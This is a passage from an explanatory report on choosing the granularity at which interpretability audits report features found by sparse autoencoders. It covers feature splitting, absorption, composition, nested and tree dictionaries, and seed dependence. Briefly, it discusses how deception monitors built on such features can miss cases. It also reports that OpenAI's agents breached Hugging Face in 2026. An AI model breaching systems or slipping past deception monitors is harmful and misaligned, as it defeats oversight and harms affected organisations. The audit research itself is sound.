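# Choosing the level of detail at which interpretability audits report a network's features

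## What does an interpretability audit examine, and what is its level of detail?

An interpretability audit examines the internal workings of a trained neural network and reports the results to someone who must judge that network. The auditor records the numbers that the network computes between input and output and tries to identify the concepts they represent, which can range from punctuation to deception. In most tests of AI systems, by contrast, the tester supplies inputs and draws conclusions about behaviour from the outputs alone.

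The auditor also has to choose how broad a unit to use when stating the finding. This breadth is the audit's level of detail, or granularity. For example, "the model represents punctuation" and "the model has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks" can rest on the same measurements. They are still different claims, because a reader would test them differently and one may be true while the other is false.

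### Purpose and readers

The idea of an audit comes from older industries such as accounting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as systematic work in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper distinguishes verification, which confirms or refutes a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. This distinction affects the level of detail. If a developer claims that its model has no internal representation of some hazardous topic, the claim determines which concept to look for, whereas an auditor who sets out to learn what a model represents must choose the units.

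Developers read an audit to learn what to change in the model. Outside evaluators want to repeat the check, and regulators want to know whether the model meets a requirement. Brundage and colleagues recommend full reports for company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summarised or redacted versions for everyone else. A single audit may well therefore need reports at more than one level of detail.

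People disagree about how far inside a network an auditor should be allowed to look. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access extends to all the internal numbers, which companies resist sharing, citing trade secrecy and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much the extra access helps by training small detector networks with varying amounts of access, data and compute. For estimating a classifier's bias between two groups, more queries and more compute helped more than deeper access. For detecting lies in the replies of four large language models, access to a first hidden layer was crucial, and data and compute added only modest gains. These detectors only label a reply as honest or a lie, whereas an interpretability audit has to explain in words what inside the model such a label is based on.

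Readers have some reason to be wary of an audit's written explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A later paper found both partly right, but their methods differed so much that nobody could compare the results directly. A regulator who had only one of the studies could not have told from it that its explanation was only partly right.

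### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Vision models compute activations from pixels in much the same way.

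A neuron is a single entry in such a list. In some parts of a network, neurons look like natural units because the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. They do not look like natural units in a language model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the residual stream has no operation that singles out individual entries.

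Even where neurons seem the natural unit to examine, many are hard to interpret simply. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. A neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A report that listed what each neuron responds to would be full of entries like these.

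The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network can give each feature one of these directions. The features then interfere a little, but tolerably as long as only a few are active at a time. For example, HTTP requests and Korean text rarely appear together, so their features can share a neuron with little interference.

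Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues note, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a network of one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though nothing here is in superposition. An auditor who finds a neuron hard to interpret therefore cannot assume that a set of clear features underlies it.

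### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for looking past neurons. It is a small, separate network that someone trains on the activations of the network under study, which itself stays unchanged. It has two parts. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder computes

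$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of $n$ activations for one token at one layer. The matrix $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of the SAE's $m$ features, and each row measures how strongly its feature is present in $\mathbf{x}$. The vector $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ shifts these measurements, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero and leaves none negative. The result, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, is a list of $m$ feature strengths. A feature "fires" on a token when its entry in this list is above zero. In the decoder, $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the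 SAE's reconstruction of the original activations.

Written as a sum, the decoder is easier to read:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$, a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how much of it to add. The sum for the question mark at the end of a sentence might have a few dozen terms, perhaps with one direction for punctuation, one for questions and others for the subject of the sentence. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and $m$ is the dictionary size.

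Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small. Leaving aside some technical additions, the loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Early SAEs used the sum of the feature strengths for $S$ (the L1 penalty), because the more natural choice, the number of active features, doesn't change under small adjustments and so provides no gradient for training. The average of that number over tokens is the SAE's L0. The L1 penalty also makes the feature strengths too low. Later designs often fix the number of active features directly, and Barez and colleagues put the commonly reported values between 32 and 150.

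An SAE earns a low loss by rebuilding activations from few parts, whether or not a person can recognise those parts. This report therefore distinguishes a feature, which is a unit found in the model (here a direction in an SAE's dictionary), from a concept, which is a category that people have chosen or named, such as "punctuation". Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal role in the model's behaviour related to it. The looser usage suits audits better because it doesn't assume that a feature matches a concept, so the auditor has to show that it does. Finding a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists six levels of claim about a feature, from its being statistically encoded in the activations up to an account that predicts the effects of changes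 it was not fitted to.

### Decomposition, description and grouping

When an audit report says "punctuation", the breadth of the word may come from any of three decisions, and people often run them together.

One decision is how finely to decompose the model. The auditor, or whoever trained the SAE, sets the dictionary size and the sparsity before seeing any features. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the same 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features in different runs, and focused their detailed study on a run with 4,096. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses punctuation to show how dictionary size can change the features. A smaller dictionary may contain one feature that fires on all punctuation marks. A larger one may instead have separate features for question marks, full stops and commas (feature splitting),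 with no single feature for punctuation in general. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several.

Once the dictionary is fixed, auditors still have to choose how broadly to describe each feature. The same feature, which fires on commas, can be reported as "commas", "pauses within a sentence" or "punctuation". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) explains one neuron of a bird-recognition model twice, once with concepts for whole birds (species, colours, shapes) and once with concepts for parts of birds. An explanation that could mix both vocabularies fitted the neuron best, but the explanations limited to one vocabulary revealed things that the mixed one did not.

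The next step is grouping, which arranges the described features under headings. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, described and grouped features in separate steps, using an SAE with 36,864 features trained on the small language model SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages on which it fired most strongly and had another language model write a short description. They then converted the descriptions to vectors and placed features with similar descriptions close together. One cluster concerns punctuation and includes a feature for the ends of sentences (full stops and ellipses), another for a wider range of sentence boundaries, and some for dashes and list markers. The clustering was based on the wording of the descriptions, not on the features' directions in the model, so a feature with a poor description would be put in the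 wrong group even if the feature itself were clean.

Suppose now that a summary for a regulator contains the line "the model represents punctuation". Quite different findings could stand behind it.

| What the auditor found | Where the breadth of "punctuation" comes from | What a test on fresh text would show |
|---|---|---|
| One feature that fires on all punctuation marks | The decomposition: a small dictionary with a broad feature | The feature fires on commas, full stops and question marks alike |
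| One feature that fires on commas | The description, which is too broad | The feature stays silent on full stops and question marks |
| Three features, one for each mark | The grouping: a heading the auditor chose | Each feature fires on its own mark, and no single feature covers all three |

The second row is an error, and a reader with access to the model could show this in minutes. The third row is harder to judge. Its heading accurately summarizes what the three features respond to, but a reader could easily think the model contains one unit for punctuation, which the auditor has not found. Someone who wanted to switch the concept off would have to remove one direction in the first row's case and three in the third's.

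Broad categories are readable, and a board or a regulator can compare them with a rule, but they may not match anything in the model. Narrow features match the model more closely, but there are too many to read. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 614 hours, or fifteen working weeks, to read the SmolLM2 dictionary. Marcílio-Jr and Eler note that current SAEs often have hundreds of thousands to millions of features, and a million would take eight years at the same pace. For comparison, when OpenAI's agents breached the software platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only outside investigation had three researchers and six days, according to Goyal and colleagues.

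Narrow features can also be hard to name. The description of one SmolLM2 feature lists file extensions, the "M" of "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and it is not obvious what shorter label would be accurate. The features of a large dictionary are "closer to the model" only in the sense that they rebuild the activations more accurately. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, the network may still use punctuation as a single quantity in its computation even where the larger dictionary no longer has an entry for it.

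## Why does one concept appear as one feature or as many?

A larger dictionary can lack the general punctuation feature found in a smaller one because an SAE's loss weighs accuracy against sparsity. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one punctuation feature. Its best direction is roughly what commas, full stops and question marks have in common, and the differences between the marks remain in the reconstruction error. With a few more features, training can reduce this error in two ways. It can keep the general feature and add one for what is distinctive about each mark, so that every comma activates two features. Or it can drop the general feature and give each mark a direction that includes the common part, so that a comma activates only one. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, but training favours the second because it has a lower sparsity penalty and uses one fewer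 feature.

Dictionary size therefore determines whether there is room for narrow features, and the reward for sparsity determines whether a broad feature survives alongside them.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. One of their examples was base64, a code that writes arbitrary data (an email attachment, say) as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The researchers recognized the third feature's pattern only after noticing its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained readable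 passages once decoded, and none of the strongest examples of the other two did.

The larger dictionary revealed a distinction that nobody had looked for. The split between letters and digits is less interesting, and Bricken and colleagues think it comes from how the model cuts text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally share one token, so a single-digit token suggests that the next token will not be a digit. An auditor studying how a model handles encoded messages might well want the feature for hidden text but not need the one for digits.

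Bricken and colleagues concluded from such cases that if large dictionaries refine small ones, finding the "correct" number of features matters less than it might seem. One could use a small dictionary as a summary and turn to a larger one for the details. However, when they traced the features for mathematical and scientific writing through dictionaries of increasing size, features at one level both split and merged to form those at the next, so a larger dictionary may not strictly refine a smaller one.

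Some splits do little harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with two features for words that begin with L, one for lower-case and one for capital. To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that fall on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's cases that it catches) into a number between 0 and 1. They count a split when an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second feature raised it by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01.

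In an audit, splitting makes feature counts nearly meaningless on their own. The claim "the model has three base64 features" depends on the dictionary used, and a smaller one would have given a different count. Splitting also leads to overly specific findings, because an auditor who finds only the feature for base64 digits, and describes it accurately, reports something much narrower than what the model represents.

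### Feature absorption

A few narrow features can cover nearly every punctuation mark, so the broad punctuation feature can disappear. But thousands of words begin with S, and a dictionary has room for features for only some of them. The "starts with S" feature therefore remains for the other words but stops activating on those that narrower features cover. Chanin and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption".

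It arises when concepts form a hierarchy, meaning that the narrow one (the child) never occurs without the broad one (the parent). The word "short" always starts with S. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activations for "short" are then $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, and an SAE can rebuild them in either of two ways:

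$$\underbrace{1\cdot\mathbf{p} + 1\cdot\mathbf{c}}_{\text{two active features}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{1\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})}_{\text{one active feature}}.$$

The reconstruction is perfect both times. The strengths add up to 2 with separate features and to 1 when the child's direction contains the parent's. (If the SAE requires every direction to have length one, as many do, the second figure is $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.4$, which is still lower.)

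The parent feature must not activate on "short", or the SAE would add $\mathbf{p}$ twice. Training prevents this by changing the parent's row in the encoder from $\mathbf{p}$ to $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c}$. The parent's score is still 1 on any other S word, but on "short" it is $(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}) = 1-1 = 0$.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues describe its degree by a number $\delta$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), and show that the expected L1 penalty from the two features is

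$$P_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + P_{\text{parent only}},$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that parent and child occur together. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$, so the loss keeps falling until absorption is complete. If the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, complete absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

Those frequencies come from an artificial test in the same paper, in which Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four known directions and trained a four-feature SAE on them. When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE developed the predicted gap and left the two unrelated features intact. Because the researchers chose the true directions themselves, they could be sure that the gap came from the SAE.

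Further tests used a less tidy hierarchy. When the parent's strength varied somewhat, the parent feature fired at only 0.22 on an input where it should have fired at 1, and it did not fire at all once the parent's true strength dropped to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at 0.67. In a real hierarchy with exceptions, a feature may therefore fire weakly instead of not at all, and an auditor who counts only strong firings would miss those cases too.

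Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real language models by studying the first letter of a word, because this concept has an undisputed right answer in every case. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a few examples of words followed by their first letters, then a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier based on one direction) for each letter on these activations, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then searched published SAEs for the feature most similar to each probe.

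One SAE, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, had a feature that seemed to detect "starts with S" cleanly, with an F1 of 0.81. This feature did not fire on "short", although a probe for the same property classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A different feature, for variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

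Removing this "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other feature. The effect vanished when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature. So the model got the letter from the "starts with S" component that the "short" feature had absorbed.

They then measured this with an absorption rate, which is the number of clear cases of absorption divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. A case is clear only if all the main features for the letter are inactive and one other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where the main features are only weakened or where several features share the absorbed role. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because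 the model has by then moved the information about the letter to another token.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones and some trained for the study on two other models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser SAEs. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, and a high L0 gave the reverse. On average, the best features came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The best value differed by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0, so I would not expect one setting to suit every concept in an audit.

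Absorption is harder for an auditor to notice than splitting. Auditors usually describe a feature by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, and those passages leave out the cases it misses. The description "starts with S" would look right, but the report would understate how often the model uses the concept. The gaps also tend to fall on common cases, since a frequent word is more likely to have its own feature. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features that are supposed to track bias or deception. If a dictionary had a general deception feature and a separate feature for some frequent kind of lie, a monitor that watched only the general feature could miss that kind of lie.

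The same gaps affect interventions. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the feature for a word's true first letter and switched on the feature for another letter, the model's answer often changed with the best SAEs. But the effect varied widely around the average, with the answer changing completely for some words and not at all for others.

Other gaps occur because a Top-K SAE allows only the $k$ highest-scoring features to fire, so a feature with a positive score can stay silent when others score higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. An auditor who finds a silent feature therefore still has to check whether a narrower one is firing in its place.

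### Feature composition

Absorption occurs only between concepts in a hierarchy, but an SAE can also merge independent concepts. Suppose a vision model sees pictures of single objects in three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). Six features can describe every picture, with two active at a time, one for the colour and one for the shape. An SAE with room for nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower.

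Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 basic features or 100 combined ones, so a dictionary of limited size may contain combined features only for the most frequent pairs. This is another reason larger dictionaries don't simply show the same features in more detail. Combined features also overlap. If the basic directions are at right angles and equally strong, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because half of each is "blue". Bussmann and colleagues use this overlap to estimate composition. They find each feature's highest similarity to any other feature and average these values over the dictionary.

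A report based on combined features is too specific. It would list "blue square" where the network may well handle colour and shape separately. This could be a serious error in a bias audit. Suppose an auditor finds a feature for female nurses. The model itself may connect the profession with women, or the SAE may have merged two independent concepts because they often appear together in text. The feature looks the same in both cases, so the auditor would need a further test before reporting a bias.

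### Rare concepts and large dictionaries

If an auditor chooses a small dictionary because of these problems, it will leave out rare concepts. A feature reduces the reconstruction error only on the tokens where it fires. Other things being equal, a feature for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens reduces the loss a thousandth as much as a feature for one that occurs once in a thousand, so training produces a feature for the rarer concept only when the dictionary has room left.

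In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They found that rarer concepts systematically needed larger dictionaries before a feature for them appeared. Even the largest dictionary had clear omissions. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

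*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that that dictionary already had about 2,800 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, assuming the model has the same architecture as the older GPT-3. The missing boroughs therefore show that the absence of a feature is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. This matters when a developer claims that its model has no internal representation of some hazardous topic. Such topics are probably rare in SAE training text, so a dictionary could easily lack a feature for one that the model has learned well.

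Making the dictionary larger would help with rare concepts, but it also gives training more room to split, absorb and combine the common ones. It also doesn't guarantee a clean feature for every concept. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when features can separate it from everything else. In an SAE that uses ReLU, the simplest activation function, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. A single feature can therefore isolate a concept only if one flat boundary fits between the concept's examples and all others. Requiring several features to fire together allows more boundaries, but this still fails if other examples lie among the concept's own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting doesn't work in every case, especially where a child has to be separated from the rest of its parent.

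### Dictionaries with several levels at once

One response is to train a single dictionary that has to keep broad and narrow features together. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls. They put the features in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to rebuild the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from an auxiliary term, the loss is

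$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of nested sizes. For Gemma-2-2B they used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. If the parent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $\mathbf{p}$ and misses only $\mathbf{c}$, for a squared error of 1. If the parent does not fire, the smallest dictionary misses both, and the error is 2. Every nested dictionary that lacks the "short" feature adds this extra error to the loss, so absorption still improves sparsity but now increases reconstruction error.

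At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar standard SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the corresponding general feature no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a feature for "Lily" and a general feature for female names that still fired on "Lily".

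The loss in reconstruction is small by comparison. At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the standard SAE explained 72%. Training took about 50% longer. I think most auditors would accept that trade, but the evidence for it comes mainly from automated scores, which Bussmann and colleagues say may miss part of what makes a feature understandable to people. In models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know the true state of the board, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over other designs.

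A Matryoshka SAE offers several levels of detail at once, but someone still has to choose the nested sizes in advance. With three sizes instead of five, the features preserved more of the language model's performance, but absorption was worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the features preserved less of the model's performance and were harder to describe. A Matryoshka SAE also doesn't record which narrow feature belongs under which broad one.

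*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) adds those links by arranging features in layers and assigning each feature either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can fire only when its parent does. The loss resembles the Matryoshka loss in that each layer and all earlier layers must together reconstruct the activations. During training, an algorithm periodically moves children that never fire to parents with more unexplained error.

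Earlier methods for finding parent features were unreliable. They treated one feature as another's parent if it fired nearly every time the other did. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens can pass this test for almost any other feature. Cao and colleagues found that a feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a feature that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", even though the time feature was only weakly active on those words.

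They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to find the direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ that best identifies the child's concept, and compute

$$\min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^{*}\cdot\mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}_c^{*}\cdot\mathbf{d}_p\big),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ are the child's and the parent's directions in the decoder. The score is high only if both point towards the concept. It isn't sufficient alone either. For a feature that fires on "Monday", the score favoured a feature for the word beginnings "Mon" and "Poly" over the one for time, and only the first condition ruled that out.

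Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAEs on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, mostly with about 24,000 features. Tree SAEs had many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than the other designs. They roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, did slightly worse on composition, and reconstructed the activations more accurately. The Matching Pursuit SAE had the most accurate reconstruction in the comparison but did worse than an ordinary Top-K SAE on both splitting and absorption, so accuracy was a poor predictor of the other results.

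The researchers report that Tree SAEs have more features that never fire than other designs, because a child can't fire unless its parent does, and that some pairs in the tree still fail the second condition. An auditor would therefore need to check the pairs before copying the tree into a report as headings and subheadings. The tree also allows each feature only one parent, although "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square". When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees linking the features of smaller and larger dictionaries, some narrow features matched several broad ones, and they showed only the closest match to keep the drawing simple.

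## Does the network itself fix the right level of detail?

If a network contained one true set of features, auditors could report that set and would not have to choose a level of detail. A dictionary of the wrong size would be a mistake. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical and require it to be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). Their experiments on two language models led them to doubt that SAEs can find one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, were more hopeful after studying two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that search software can compare passages.

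### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 features to 98,304. They then moved features from one SAE into another and measured how the reconstruction error changed, a method they call stitching. Stitching is easy because an SAE's output is a sum over its features, so an extra feature only adds a term.

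When they added features one at a time from the dictionary of 1,536 to the dictionary of 768, some lowered the error. These are "novel" features, which carry information that the smaller dictionary lacks. Others raised the error, because the smaller dictionary already had something similar and the sum now included it twice. Leask and colleagues call these "reconstruction" features. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A feature with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the larger dictionary counts as novel if

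$$\max_j \, \cos\!\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}},\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}}\big) < 0.7 .$$

The cutoff of 0.7 was chosen because it roughly separated the features that helped from those that hurt. For two published sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the best cutoff was 0.4, so a cutoff that works for one model may misclassify features in another.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Both SAEs reconstruct tokens worse when this feature fires than when it doesn't, but the gap is about twice as large for the smaller SAE (0.59 against 0.29). Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and an auditor who used it would have had no feature for "make sure" to report,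 broad or narrow.

Reconstruction features have to replace existing features instead. Leask and colleagues linked features in the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded the cutoff, then swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always lowered the L0. Some features in the larger dictionary linked to several in the smaller one, which shows that the larger dictionary had combined features as well as split them. If it had only split them, each of its features would have linked to a single broad feature.

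### Breaking features into parts

To see what the combined features consist of, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE has 2,304 features, about four of which are active for each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. It split "Rugby" into sports, words that begin with R and references to Ireland, among others, and "Android" into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

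They checked these decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that features in large dictionaries are often compositions of features from small ones and therefore not atomic.

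However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. Nearly all the parts listed for "Einstein" would also fit Max Planck, so some of what is specific to Einstein may well lie in the unexplained 45%. The five-candidate test can't rule this out, because four of the candidates were random features that a rough description would usually be enough to reject.

Leask and colleagues also tried to predict labels, such as the sentiment of a product review or the language of a text, from the single best feature of each dictionary. The best dictionary size depended on the dataset, and larger dictionaries were not reliably better. Partly for this reason, they call the choice of size subjective and recommend fitting it to the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist and might be found by another method, and they did not study dictionaries with millions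 of features.

### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If the network fixed its own features, the seed should not matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

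The features of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once for the encoder and once for the decoder, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

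Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained from different random seeds on the small open model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding SAEs from more seeds raised the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in any of the other eight.

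Many of the features without a partner are easy to understand. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature fires. Features that many SAEs shared had better descriptions on average, but many unshared features also had good ones. One unshared feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE has a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and fires on short groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor using the first SAE could accurately report a feature for these citations that an auditor using the second might not find.

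The overlap shrank as the dictionary grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for Top-K SAEs. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used mostly smaller dictionaries and an L1-style penalty, found that 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. They also used an easier test, which compared only the decoders and let several features share one match.

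Published SAEs may also agree partly because they share a random seed. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's widely used public collection, started from the same one. An auditor who finds the same feature in several of these SAEs therefore has less independent confirmation than it seems.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides the space of activations in a useful way, but that researchers should not treat its features as a list of those the model truly uses. SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features because the loss has many local minima, and the seed influences which one training ends in. This doesn't show that the network lacks a true set of features, since all the SAEs could be imperfect approximations of the same set.

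### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues develop that possibility into a theory. They assume that a true set exists, derive what SAEs should then find and compare the result with real dictionaries. Their assumption is that the network's vector for any input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i ,$$

where each $\mathbf{a}_i$ is a fixed direction (an "atom"), $z_i(x)\ge 0$ is its strength, and at most $K$ of the $M$ strengths are above zero for any one input. This looks like the sum in an SAE's decoder, but it describes the network, and neither $M$ nor $K$ is known.

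The directions must also be different enough that one can recover the strengths from the vector. Writing $A$ for the matrix of directions, the condition is

$$\|A\mathbf{v}\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_2 \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries,}$$

for some constant $\gamma > 0$. If two lists of at most $K$ strengths produced the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A$ would send it to zero. The condition forbids this unless the two lists are identical.

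The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that reconstructs $f$ exactly. Let that dictionary have $m$ features, with at most $k$ active on any input. If every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, then:

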